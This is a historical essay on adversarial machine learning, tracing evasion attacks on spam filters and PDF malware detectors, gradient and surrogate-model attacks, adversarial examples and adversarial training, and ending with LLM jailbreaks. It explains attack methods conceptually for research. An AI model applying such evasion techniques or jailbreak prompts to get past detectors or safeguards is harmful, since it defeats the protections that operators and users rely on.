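Computer scientists had been holding meetings on machine learning for security since at least 2003. In their introduction to a journal's special topic on the subject, Chan and Lippmann (2006) counted two workshops and two edited books. They described this research as using learning to detect attacks more efficiently and reliably. Several separate groups were studying attacks on the learning itself.

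Dalvi, Domingos and Lowd worked at the University of Washington, and Lowd wrote his spam papers with Meek of Microsoft. At Berkeley, Anthony Joseph and Doug Tygar led a group that included Nelson, Rubinstein and Barreno. Barreno included the classification in his doctoral work, *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Barreno, 2008). Roli's group was at Cagliari. Pavel Laskov worked on learning-based intrusion detection in Berlin and later in Tübingen.

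In 2007 Laskov and Richard Lippmann of MIT organised a workshop at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. According to NIPS's *Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments for Computer Security*, its purpose was to find out whether different security applications had common problems and solutions, and to get security and machine learning researchers talking to each other. Laskov and Lippmann also edited a 2010 special issue of the journal *Machine Learning*, whose call for papers traced the discussion back to the workshop. The issue contained only four papers. One was the revised Berkeley classification, and the others dealt with corrupted features, malicious code that rewrites itself, and web pages designed to deceive search engines.

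AISec, a workshop on artificial intelligence and security, began in 2008 and gave the groups a regular meeting place. By 2011 Nelson had moved from Berkeley to Tübingen. The workshop's programme that year includes a paper he wrote with Biggio of Cagliari and Laskov (researchr, 2011). The three published the attack on support vector machines a year later. AISec reached its tenth edition in 2017.

Joseph, Tygar, Laskov and Roli then organised a workshop at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. It ran from 9 to 14 September 2012, according to Schloss Dagstuhl's *Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security* (2012), although Biggio and Roli date it to 2013, the year its two publications appeared. The 29 participants included Lowd, Scheffer, Brückner, Rubinstein and Biggio, so most of the groups covered in this history were represented.

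Schloss Dagstuhl reports that a major concern was people's reluctance to use learning in security at all. Participants wanted methods that human operators could understand and guide. They also saw a need for benchmarks and a proper definition of a secure learning system. Six years earlier, the Berkeley group had first asked whether such a system could be secure. In the manifesto that followed the meeting, Joseph, Laskov and colleagues listed possible applications outside traditional computer security, including computer vision, mainly for recognising people by their faces or other physical features.

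Joseph, Nelson, Rubinstein and Tygar later wrote a textbook, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, based largely on the Berkeley group's own studies of SpamBayes, network monitoring, privacy and query-based evasion.

### The name

The field took some time to settle on a name. Dalvi and colleagues used the term "adversarial classification" in 2004, and Lowd and Meek used "adversarial learning" in 2005. The Berkeley group also used "secure learning", and Joseph and colleagues still referred to the "secure learning community" in their report on the Dagstuhl workshop.

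NIPS's description of the 2007 workshop includes the phrase "adversarial machine learning problems", but this may only mean machine learning problems that involve an adversary. Among these publications, the earliest clear use of "adversarial machine learning" as a field's name is in Tygar's invited talk on the subject at AISec in 2010, although someone may well have used it that way before. Huang and colleagues expanded the talk into a paper the following year, in which they call adversarial machine learning "an emerging field of study".

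Huang and colleagues defined adversarial machine learning as the study of effective machine learning techniques against an adversarial opponent, and held that designers must understand attacks to resist them. Vassilev and colleagues instead define it as the study of attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning systems.

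## From linear filters to neural networks: gradient attacks and adversarial examples

By the time the field had a name, researchers understood evasion well for linear classifiers and fairly well for classifiers with one convex class, but much less well for other nonlinear classifiers, such as neural networks. According to Biggio and Roli, the idea was spreading that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to evade. An experiment on malicious PDF files seemed to confirm it.

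### A detector that seemed immune

In *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure* (2013), Šrndić and Laskov described a detector that uses only how a file is organised and ignores its text and scripts. Its features are structural paths, which give the location of each element in the file. The path /OpenAction/JS, for example, leads to a script that runs when someone opens the file, and is a sign of malware. /Metadata is a sign of a harmless file, because malware authors tend to leave metadata out to keep their files small.

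Šrndić and Laskov assumed that the attacker knew the trained classifier but could only add content, since removing anything might stop the malicious code from working. To evade a linear SVM, he can add the paths with the most negative weights, just as a spammer adds good words. They also trained an SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which scores a file x by its similarity to the training files xᵢ:

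score(x) = Σ aᵢ × k(x, xᵢ) + b, where k(x, xᵢ) = exp(−γ × ‖x − xᵢ‖²)

The similarity k is 1 for identical files and approaches 0 as they differ more, at a rate set by γ. The weight aᵢ is positive for malicious training files and negative for harmless ones, and b is a constant. This classifier is nonlinear, so the effect of adding a path depends on what else the file contains.

The attack on linear SVMs failed against the RBF SVM. Šrndić and Laskov then took the file that the RBF SVM rated most clearly harmless and copied all its features into 5,000 malicious files. The RBF SVM missed 30 of the malicious files, up from 28 before the change, while the same attack cut a linear SVM's accuracy to about 50%. They gave the attack's success rate against the RBF SVM as 0.025%, although 2 in 5,000 is 0.04%. They said they had no rigorous explanation but attributed the result to the nonlinear transformation,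 which they thought an attacker would find hard to invert.

Their own field trial gave a reason for caution. In one of its ten weeks, the detector missed 37% of the malicious files, mainly because 1,842 of them had the same structure and fell just on the harmless side of the boundary. The detector caught another group of files that had the same paths plus eleven more, so the 1,842 files it missed differed little from files it caught.

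The copying attack was a poor way to look for such files because it ignored which changes would lower this classifier's score. Suppose an RBF filter has learned from four equally weighted messages, and the similarity between two messages halves with each word by which they differ. The spam examples are "free refinance" and an earlier padded advertisement, "free refinance thesis meeting". The ham examples are "thesis meeting" and "free refinance Tuesday". The second ham message is from a brother asking whether the recipient is free on Tuesday to talk about refinancing.

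| Message | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| free refinance | +0.69 | spam |
| thesis meeting | −0.72 | ham |
| free refinance thesis meeting | +0.88 | spam |
| free refinance Tuesday | −0.41 | ham |

Copying the words of "Thesis meeting", the most clearly legitimate of the four, into the advertisement raises the advertisement's score, but adding only "Tuesday" gets it through. Biggio and Roli objected to the PDF experiment on these grounds. Its attack was good enough for linear classifiers but too simple for nonlinear ones, and a classifier that withstands an attack designed for another type of classifier may still fail against one designed for it.

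### Following the gradient

An attacker can find the word "Tuesday" by calculating the gradient of the score. The gradient is a list with one number per feature, and each number is the rate at which the score changes when that feature increases and the others stay the same. For a linear classifier,

score(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b, so the gradient is (w₁, w₂, …)

A linear filter's gradient is its list of weights, which is the same for every message, so a spammer who adds the most effective good words first is already carrying out a gradient attack.

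For a nonlinear classifier, the gradient changes from message to message, so the attacker has to recalculate it after each change he makes. If we treat the words in the RBF filter as continuous amounts, the gradient at "free refinance" is −0.69 for "Tuesday" and +0.26 for both "thesis" and "meeting". The attacker should therefore add "Tuesday" and leave the other two out.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, turned this into a general method for any classifier whose score has a gradient. Šrndić and Laskov were among the co-authors. The attacker starts from a malicious example x⁰ and solves

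minimise score(x), subject to distance(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

The limit d_max represents the most effort the attacker can make, such as the number of words he can add without spoiling his message. He takes a small step against the gradient, returns to the nearest permitted point if he has gone beyond the limit, and repeats this until the score stops falling. If the features are counts, he instead makes the permitted change that best matches the gradient's direction.

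The search can get stuck where the score is flat. It can also lead to inputs unlike any training data, where the score is unreliable because nothing in training constrained it. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a second term to what the attacker minimises:

score(x) − λ × average similarity of x to known legitimate examples

The number λ sets the weight of the mimicry term, which favors examples that resemble real data. Mimicry usually makes the attacker change more features, but it can lead him out of a flat region and towards examples that the classifier reliably accepts.

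An attacker who doesn't know the classifier's weights can train a surrogate classifier and calculate gradients on that. In the experiments, the attacker knew the features and the type of classifier. He collected 100 files, recorded how the target labelled them, trained the surrogate on those labels and attacked it. His success depended on how often the files altered to fool the surrogate also fooled the target, an effect called transfer.

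Biggio and colleagues tested the method on 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files, using half of them to train each classifier. The features were counts of about 100 keywords, and the attacker could add up to 50 keywords but not remove any. They set each classifier's threshold so that it wrongly blocked 0.5% of harmless files. The attacker almost always evaded the linear SVM with five to ten additions. He could also evade the RBF SVM, but needed somewhat more additions. He succeeded almost as often with only the surrogate as with full knowledge.

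Neural networks at first seemed much more robust. Their score was almost flat far from the boundary, so for many files the gradient gave the attacker no useful direction. The mimicry term supplied one, and the attack then worked much better. The networks had seemed robust partly because the search had failed. Biggio and Roli describe the same problem in later defences that tried to hide a deep network's gradient. Attackers got round those defences by using surrogate models whose scores changed more smoothly.

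*Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) credits these experiments as the first to show that attackers could evade nonlinear malware detectors. The experiments did not directly repeat the earlier test, because their detectors used keyword counts rather than structural paths. But Biggio and Roli report that Šrndić and Laskov later used the gradient attack themselves and found that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all.

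Biggio and colleagues also applied the attack to images from MNIST, a public collection of 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits. They altered a 3 until a classifier labelled it 7. The result only weakly resembled a 7 without mimicry, but looked like a mixture of the two digits with it. Biggio and Roli later described this as an attack on nonlinear classifiers, but the original experiment used a linear SVM.

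### The smallest change that alters a label

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues at Google, New York University and elsewhere wrote *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (posted in 2013 and published in 2014) to understand what deep neural networks learn, not to study security. A deep network passes its input through many layers of units, each of which adds up weighted inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The researchers first looked at which images activated particular units most strongly. These images had features in common, but so did the images that most strongly activated random combinations of units, so single units had no special meaning.

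They also looked for the smallest change that would make a network give an image a different label. According to Biggio and Roli, they expected to see the background or the shape of the object change noticeably. For an image x with pixel values between 0 and 1 and a chosen wrong label l, they sought the change r that would

minimise ‖r‖, subject to label(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r still between 0 and 1

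Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of r and the network's loss for label l, and adjusted the weighting until the label changed. They called the resulting images adversarial examples.

The changes were almost invisible. AlexNet, a network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, labelled altered pictures of other things as ostriches. The average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065, less than two of the 255 steps between black and white. Szegedy and colleagues found such an image for every picture they tried, on every network they studied. Random noise had far less effect. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made digits almost unreadable, but the classifier still labelled 51% of them correctly. Changes of about 0.06 chosen for a particular network made it misclassify every digit.

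They tested transfer by splitting the MNIST training images into two halves of 30,000 and training networks on each. They then altered test images to fool one network and tested the other networks on them. The table gives the resulting error rates, first for the smallest changes that fooled the original network and then for the same changes enlarged to a distortion of 0.1.

| Network shown the altered images | Smallest changes | Enlarged changes | Random noise of 0.1 |
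|---|---|---|---|
| The one they were made to fool | 100% | 100% | 2.6% |
| Different layer sizes, same training images | 26.2% | 98% | 2.8% |
| Same layer sizes, other half of the images | 5.9% | 43% | 2.7% |

Compared with random noise of a similar size, which caused 2.4% errors, the smallest changes transferred poorly to a network trained on other images. The enlarged changes transferred much better. A change just large enough to cross one network's decision boundary can easily fall short of another's, while a larger change in the same direction may cross both. The networks must therefore have shared weaknesses, even though they had learned from different images.

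Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might lie in tiny pockets near every image, yet be so rare that they almost never turn up in test data. They also calculated an upper limit on how much each of AlexNet's eight layers could magnify a change. Multiplied together, these limits come to almost 800,000. This large product doesn't prove that tiny changes can have large effects, though a small one would have ruled that out.

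One of their results did not fit the idea that depth or nonlinearity caused adversarial examples. An average distortion of 0.062 was enough to make a linear digit classifier get every training image wrong, similar to the 0.058 and 0.065 required for two networks with hidden layers (layers between input and output). Very strong regularisation raised the linear classifier's figure to 0.14, but it also raised the error on ordinary test images from 7.4% to 20%.

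### Many small changes that add up

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Their argument starts with a linear classifier that has n features and weights with an average size of m. The attacker may change every feature by up to ε. If he raises the features with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights, each by the full ε, the score rises by

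ε × m × n

With 1,000 features, weights of size 0.1 and a shift of 0.05 in each feature, the score rises by 0.05 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 5. That equals the score of "free refinance" on the example filter, although each feature has changed only slightly. With ten features, the score would rise by only 0.05. If the attacker chose each direction at random, most of the changes would cancel out, and even with 1,000 features the score would typically move by only about 0.16. This is why noise is so much less harmful than a deliberate change of the same size.

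The best attack depends on how the attacker's changes are limited. Lowd and Meek penalized the spammer for the total of his changes, so his best attack is to change only the feature with the most effect per unit of penalty. Goodfellow and colleagues limited the change to each feature separately, so their attacker does best by changing every feature. Separate limits suit images, where people may not notice a slight change to every pixel.

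Modern networks are nonlinear, but their designers choose units that behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore expected an attack on a linear approximation to work on the real network. They calculated the gradient of the training loss J with respect to the input and kept only its signs:

altered x = x + ε × sign(gradient of J at x)

This fast gradient sign method requires one gradient calculation per image, while Szegedy and colleagues' method required a long search. It calculates how the loss depends on the input using backpropagation, the procedure developers already use to find how the loss depends on a network's weights.

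On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.25 per pixel, the method made a linear classifier mislabel 99.9% of digits and a neural network mislabel 89.4%. The network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. Changes this large are visible, but people can still read the digits. For an ImageNet network, a change of 0.007 altered the label of the paper's example photograph. That change is equivalent to the smallest step in an ordinary digital image.

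The linear explanation also suggests why adversarial examples transfer between models. If only the direction of the change matters, adversarial examples fill broad regions rather than tiny pockets. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved a digit further along one such direction, the wrong labels stayed the same over long stretches. Networks trained on similar data should learn similar weights, so a direction that fools one should fool others. To test this, they gave a linear classifier examples made to fool a neural network. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time.

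Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that this did not account for all the errors or all the transfer. An RBF network agreed with the neural network's wrong answer only 54.3% of the time when both were wrong. The RBF network mislabelled 55.4% of the altered digits, but with an average confidence of only 1.2%. They took this as evidence that models that are more nonlinear could resist attack, though they could not train a deep network of this kind to be accurate. The test used a single step in one direction, a much weaker attack than the repeated steps Biggio and colleagues had used to evade RBF SVMs.

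### Two questions an attack can answer

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change to an image that would fool a network, while Biggio and colleagues set a limit on the changes and tried to make the classifier as wrong as possible within it. On the linear example filter, the smallest change that gets "free refinance" through is adding "thesis" and "meeting", which gives a score of exactly 0. Adding "Tuesday" as well lowers the score to −1. If the developer then lowers the threshold to −0.5, the filter blocks the first message but still accepts the second.

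The smallest change that causes an error measures how sensitive a classifier is around a particular input, which is useful for studying whether a network responds to images the way people do. A developer preparing for attacks, however, needs to know how many errors an attacker of a given strength can cause. Biggio and Roli therefore recommended maximum-confidence attacks, repeated with larger and larger limits on the change to produce a security evaluation curve. They considered it a misconception that adversarial examples have to be as close as possible to the original, since a real attacker who can change the input further has no reason to stop at the decision boundary. They noted that Carlini and Wagner had used high-confidence examples to defeat several defences proposed against the smallest changes.

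Biggio and Roli also objected that finding the smallest changes that cause errors gives guarantees only for an average amount of distortion. This is true if a developer has only a single average, such as 0.062, because some images may need far less. But a developer who knew the true smallest change for every test image could find the error rate for any strength of attack by counting how many changes fell within that limit. In practice, a search on a neural network may miss the smallest change, and a search for the most confident error may also stop too early.

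### Adversarial training and the earlier anticipating filters

Szegedy and colleagues had already mixed adversarial examples into a network's training data, mainly to improve its accuracy on ordinary digits. A small network's test error fell from about 1.6% to below 1.2%. Their slow search made larger experiments impractical. With the fast method, Goodfellow and colleagues could produce new adversarial examples throughout training, and they minimised

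½ × loss on the original image + ½ × loss on the altered image

This method, called adversarial training, cut the error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. A larger network trained this way mislabelled only about 0.78% of ordinary digits. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, leaving the error rate on altered digits at 86% to 90%. The adversarially trained network was still overconfident, with an average confidence of 81.4% on the altered digits it mislabelled.

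Like adversarial training, Dalvi and colleagues' anticipating filter prepared for simulated attacks, and Biggio and Roli point out that neither method formally guarantees robustness. But Dalvi and colleagues' main method calculated a single reply, while adversarial training calculates new attacks against the network as its weights change. Adversarial training also keeps the original images in training, so, unlike their filter, it prepares for undisguised inputs.

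A closer ancestor is the method of Globerson and Roweis, who trained an SVM on the most harmful deletion of features from each message. Goodfellow and colleagues likewise described their training as minimising the worst-case error. For a linear classifier the worst case is exact: the attacker can move every example's score towards the wrong side by

ε × Σ |wᵢ|

The absolute values of the example filter's weights add up to 11, so shifting each feature by 0.1 can move the score by up to 1.1. Xu and colleagues had derived ordinary regularisation by limiting the total change across all training messages. Here the attacker can change every example by the full amount, and the effect on the loss fades for examples that the classifier already gets right by a wide margin. An ordinary penalty on the weights doesn't fade, and Goodfellow and colleagues found that even a small one kept their network from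 fitting the training data.

For a deep network, one gradient step only approximates the worst case. Unlike the first player in a Stackelberg game, the training also doesn't account for how the attacker would respond to the next version of the network. Most small changes to the weights leave the sign of the gradient unchanged, so the calculation treats each altered image as fixed. Goodfellow and colleagues tried smoother attacks that took the attacker's response into account, but these improved accuracy less.

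The 17.9% figure has the same weakness as Dalvi and colleagues' results, because the test used the same kind of attack as the training. A longer search might have found many more errors.

### Image classifiers on public benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Developers of later defences often tested them against attacks that were too weak. RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* counts more than 2,000 papers on the subject and aims to separate real progress from overestimated robustness. It tests every model with the same set of white-box and black-box attacks, called AutoAttack, so a model is less likely to pass merely because one search fails to find an adversarial example.

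Its ranking with the most entries uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 of its 255 steps. A 2019 model downloadable from RobustBench classifies 59.53% of the images correctly under attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a comparison published in July 2026, gives 75.28% for the most robust model, which classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly. The CIFAR-10 models in the comparison date from 2018 to 2024, so it records no progress on this test in 2025 or 2026.

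Robust models are also less accurate than standard models on ordinary images. The table gives Bunzel's averages for the models in three rankings. The last column compares each robust model with a standard model of the same or a similar design.

| Images and limit on each colour value | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Accuracy lost compared with a standard model |
|---|---|---|---|
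| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8 steps | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4 steps | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes instead of ten. For many of the CIFAR models, Bunzel used the accuracy figure for a related design because none was available for the exact one. When he left these models out, the loss on CIFAR-100 fell to 14 points, but the loss on CIFAR-10 rose slightly to 7.9.

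The percentages under attack are upper limits, since a better attack could lower them. Each is also a single point on a security evaluation curve. A model that withstands changes of 8 steps may fail at 16, or against an attacker who covers only part of the picture.

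## When the field began, and what changed when its subject changed

Some researchers date adversarial machine learning to 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues published their adversarial examples. Biggio and Roli call this the primary misconception about the field. In *Wild Patterns*, they argue that the field began ten years earlier and that researchers on deep networks later rediscovered much of what others already knew.

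### The argument against 2014

Biggio and Roli date the field's first work to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues studied how spammers could fool a linear classifier. Lowd and Meek followed in 2005. Biggio and Roli regard the altered spam in these papers as the first adversarial examples, because a few well-chosen changes fooled the filter and left the message readable. They cite workshops and a journal issue from the following years as proof that the field was well established before 2014. They argue that deep network researchers worked independently of the field and so repeated some of its findings.

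They give less evidence that anyone believed the 2014 date. They list eleven papers that accept it "implicitly" but don't quote any that state it, so their complaint is mainly about missing citations.

They also have an interest in the answer, because both co-wrote the 2013 paper on gradient attacks. *Wild Patterns* credits that paper with the first experiment on transfer between models. The timeline in *Wild Patterns* dates each work by peer-reviewed publication, which puts the 2013 paper a year ahead of Szegedy and colleagues'. If preprints count, both appeared in 2013.

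Leading researchers on deep networks nevertheless accepted the main point. Gilmer, Adams, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) write in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that machine learning security has a long history, and that most research on defences against small changes developed without close connections to it. Goodfellow had co-written the two best-known early papers on adversarial examples. Carlini (2018), who has broken many proposed defences, put the 2013 paper by Biggio and colleagues first in a reading list for newcomers.

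### Five possible starting dates

The field's starting date depends on what counts as its first work. The table applies three criteria: the target is a classifier learned from examples, the opponent has a more specific goal than causing errors, and someone has published an analysis or an attack.

| Date | Work | Learned classifier | Opponent with a goal | Published analysis or attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
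| 1985–1993 | Valiant, then Kearns and Li, on malicious errors | yes | no | analysis |
| 2002 | Matsumoto and colleagues' fake fingerprints | doubtful | yes | attack |
| January 2004 | Graham-Cumming's test of POPFile | yes | yes | attack, in a talk |
| August 2004 | Dalvi and colleagues' game | yes | yes | both |
| 2014 | Szegedy and colleagues' adversarial examples | yes | no | both |

If adversarial machine learning doesn't require an attacker with a goal, its history has to start in 1985, with Valiant's adversary. *Wild Patterns* dates the earliest poisoning attacks to 2006, and its 125 references include neither Valiant nor Kearns and Li. That is reasonable if the field begins with attacks on particular systems, but Biggio and Roli never state that criterion.

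They do mention that the fake fingerprints came before 2004. In 2002, Matsumoto and colleagues used plastic-like materials to make prints that misled fingerprint recognition systems. But a fingerprint reader can compare a print with a stored one using rules an engineer wrote, without training on labelled examples. Gilmer and colleagues point out that deliberately altered inputs can also fool hand-written programs and people. If the field included attacks on systems that don't learn from data, it would have begun long before 2002, because camouflage would count.

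Graham-Cumming's experiment meets all three criteria if a conference talk counts as publication. Biggio and Roli leave it out, but *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites it as an example of the field's early work. If only peer-reviewed papers count, the earliest work is from 2004 and includes both Dalvi and colleagues' paper and Wittel and Wu's filter tests. Biggio and Roli describe those tests as preliminary and the attacks as ad hoc. They therefore credit Dalvi, Lowd and their co-authors with the first systematic treatment.

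The best starting date for the study of attacks on learned classifiers in general is 2004, although the theory of poisoning is almost twenty years older. The paper by Szegedy and colleagues, who had no attacker in mind, marks the start of a narrower subject, almost invisible changes to the inputs of deep networks.

### Which findings were rediscoveries

In some of the cases Biggio and Roli list, the later method is the same as the earlier one. In a 2018 paper, Madry and colleagues attacked deep networks with the repeated gradient steps that Biggio and colleagues had used in 2013 against SVMs and small neural networks. Madry and colleagues also trained networks on the images this attack produced, so that the networks would learn to withstand the worst changes it could find. Globerson and Roweis had used the same principle in 2006.

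The use of surrogate models also closely matches earlier work. In 2016 Papernot and colleagues proposed a defence called distillation, which hid a network's gradient from attackers. A year later, Papernot and another group of co-authors got round it with a surrogate, as Biggio and colleagues had done in 2013. The later attack added a way to choose queries that improve the surrogate. The 2013 paper also repeated an older idea, since Graham-Cumming had used a second Bayesian filter as a surrogate for POPFile in January 2004.

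Biggio and Roli also see similarities to their own attacks in those of Carlini and Wagner, who in 2017 looked for the smallest change that would produce an error with a chosen level of confidence, rather than the most confident error within a limit on the size of the change. On the example filter, the smallest change that lowers the score of "free refinance" to −1 is to add "thesis", "meeting" and "Tuesday". The lowest score that three added words can reach is also −1. Both searches involve the same trade-off between the size of a change and its effect, but one fixes the effect and the other fixes the size.

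Other early and later methods are only similar. Biggio and Roli consider adversarial training "not very different" from Dalvi and colleagues' filter, although that filter calculated only a single reply. Xu and colleagues found a link between regularisation and worst-case changes, which applies only in part to deep networks. In a linear classifier, a penalty on the weights limits the effect of a change to any input, but a deep network's gradient varies from input to input. Penalising the gradient at the training images therefore limits only the effect of very small changes near those images.

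Biggio and Roli's chronology is doubtful on one point. They credit a 2008 paper from their group with first proposing random answers as an effective way to hide a classifier from attackers. But Barreno and colleagues had suggested randomness as a defence in 2006, and Lowd and Meek had considered inconsistent answers even earlier but rejected them.

Researchers on deep networks also repeated Šrndić and Laskov's mistake of trusting a classifier because an unsuitable attack had failed against it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that ICLR, a machine learning conference, had accepted that year, and got round seven of them. Some defences make the usual gradient search fail without removing the errors that search is meant to find, much as flat scores had made neural networks look safe in 2013. According to Gilmer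 and colleagues, three papers by Carlini and his co-authors showed that a total of 18 defences were weaker than reported. Knowing the earlier work might have prevented some of this, though the 2013 paper was only a few years old.

### From a few papers to thousands

Research on adversarial examples grew quickly after 2014. Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 preprints in two years. By November 2019, a list linked from Carlini's reading list had more than 1,000 papers. It had 13,697 entries when he stopped updating it in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*, having grown by roughly 2,000 a year since the end of 2019.

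A research group at Waseda University has continued Carlini's list, adding 2,806 papers by 1 September 2026, or about eight a day. This figure isn't strictly comparable with his, because the group selects papers with a logistic regression classifier trained on his entries and keeps everything that scores at least 40%. The group's list includes many papers on poisoning and on attacks against language models. Both lists also count preprints, which makes them a poor measure of the spam research of the early 2000s.

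Most of this growth came from computer vision and machine learning. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) counts over 3,000 preprints since the first survey of the subject, and reports rising numbers of papers at both fields' leading conferences and journals. The move away from security conferences was only partial, since some earlier work had already appeared elsewhere. Dalvi and colleagues had published at a data mining conference, and the attack on SVMs appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2012. Research on the older applications also continued. Waseda University's list of papers for August 2026 includes studies of fraudulent text messages, malware detectors and network monitors.

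The Cagliari group moved to images too. In 2017 it attacked the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot that recognises 28 household objects. In 2024 Cinà, Rony and colleagues, including Biggio and Roli, built *AttackBench*, a benchmark for gradient attacks on image classifiers. They wanted a fair comparison because the inventors of each new attack had tested it under their own conditions and had often reported that it beat earlier attacks.

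### What a small change measures

Spammers altered images years before researchers did. Developers responded to image spam by matching signatures of known images and using programs to read text in pictures. The spammers then covered their pictures with random noise, which made them look much like the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated visitors. Anyone could see the alterations, but this did not matter to the spammers as long as customers could read the offer.

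In research on adversarial examples, the attacker usually receives a randomly chosen image and may change each pixel only slightly. Lowd and Meek's spammer also tried to stay close to a starting point, but he chose it himself. It was his ideal advertisement, and distance from it represented lost sales. For images, distance represents how visible the change is, which matters only to an attacker who needs to hide it. The older measure was more relevant to the attacker's motives, although its values were guesses.

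The classifier changed as well. People chose the features of a spam filter, and a developer could protect it by spreading the weights over more words. In the iCub system, a deep network turned each picture into features and an SVM classified them. The Cagliari researchers altered a picture of laundry detergent until the system labelled it a cup. They then made the SVM reject any picture whose features lay far from those of the training images. This helped only against small changes. After larger ones, the features of the detergent were indistinguishable from those of real cups, although the picture still looked nothing like a cup. No choice of weights in the SVM could separate the two, so Biggio and Roli concluded that developers would have to retrain or redesign the deeper layers of the network.

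### Whether anyone attacks this way

Gilmer and colleagues asked which real attackers would have to keep their changes invisible. They sorted attackers by what they are free to submit:

- a given input with changes that nobody can detect
- a given input with any changes that preserve its content
- any input that looks genuine
- any input that carries a certain content, such as an advertisement or working malware
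- anything at all

They found realistic cases for every kind of attacker except the first. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match must keep the fight watchable, but his viewers will tolerate odd cropping or a large border. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can hold anything in front of its camera. Spammers and malware authors belong to the fourth group and can write their messages and programs from scratch.

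Papers on defences often gave the example of an attacker who alters a stop sign very slightly so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues replied that the attacker could knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which works every time and takes no knowledge of machine learning. A car must cope with missing signs anyway, because wind also blows them down. Gilmer and colleagues doubted that a classifier would be an improvement if it resisted invisible changes but misread ordinary signs more often.

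They also objected that the usual limits on pixel changes do not measure visibility. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to notice, but where black meets white it changes some pixels by the full 255 steps. A test that lets each pixel change by at most 8 steps excludes this shift, although an attacker could easily make it.

Gilmer and colleagues exempted some of the research on spam, malware and network intrusion from their criticism because it described attackers realistically. They objected to defence papers that claimed to improve security, but accepted that there could be other reasons to study small changes.

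Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) extended the criticism to the attacker's methods in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, which grew out of a 2022 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl. The team, drawn from two universities and companies including Meta and Norton, reported abundant evidence that actual attackers use simple tactics. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) summarises their result by saying that they failed to identify any real attacker who computes gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the point for network monitors, whose operators neither reveal the model nor let outsiders query it.

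The incidents that Biggio and Roli cite as real poisoning fit this description. Microsoft shut down Tay, a chatbot that learned from Twitter users, after 16 hours because it had begun to post racist comments. The antivirus company Kaspersky denied accusations that it had submitted harmless files as malware to a shared database so that rival products would block them. Neither attack, if the second happened, required any calculation.

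This evidence has limits, because an altered file does not show how the attacker found the alteration. Simple tactics can also produce the same result as a gradient-based attack, as when a spammer learns by trial and error which words help most against a linear filter. A defence also has to last, and attackers may be using simple methods only because those methods still work.

### Small changes as a test

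The usual defence of research on small changes does not depend on real attackers. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini and colleagues accept security as one reason to test a classifier, but they describe robustness as a measure of progress separate from ordinary accuracy. Even when a classifier is more accurate than people, an attacker can often reduce its accuracy to that of random guessing with changes that would not fool a person. Carlini and colleagues take this as a sign that machines and people make decisions in fundamentally different ways, though they note that some adversarial examples also seem to fool people who have very little time to look.

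Rando and colleagues add that resistance to small changes was necessary but not sufficient for security. An attacker who can do more can still make small changes, so a classifier that fails against small changes also fails against him. This holds if the attacker controls the exact pixel values, as he does when he uploads a file, but not if he puts a sticker on a sign, because the camera, the light and the angle alter the pixels again.

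The test also made methods comparable, because everyone could count errors on the same images under the same limit. Gilmer and colleagues' more realistic attackers are much harder to turn into a benchmark, since a program can't easily decide whether an altered boxing match is still worth watching. But a precise test is useful for security only if better scores go with better protection, and nobody has shown this for the attackers they describe. The scientific argument for the test is stronger. A network that calls a bus an ostrich after a change too small to see has not learned to recognise buses the way people do, whether or not anyone would profit from the error.

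### Language models

In a paper posted in 2025 and published at ICML in 2026, Rando and colleagues, from Anthropic and ETH Zurich, argue that even this simple problem remains largely unsolved after a decade. They say the field has now moved to large language models, whose problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

Their main example is the jailbreak, a prompt that makes a model produce harmful content despite its developer's safeguards. An image attack needs some limit on the changes, because turning a picture of a cat into one of a dog also changes the correct answer. A jailbreak prompt has no such natural limit, because instructions for making a bomb are unacceptable whatever the user wrote. "Harmful" also has no formal definition. Researchers often ask another language model to judge the answers, and some of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack,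 even a harmless one.

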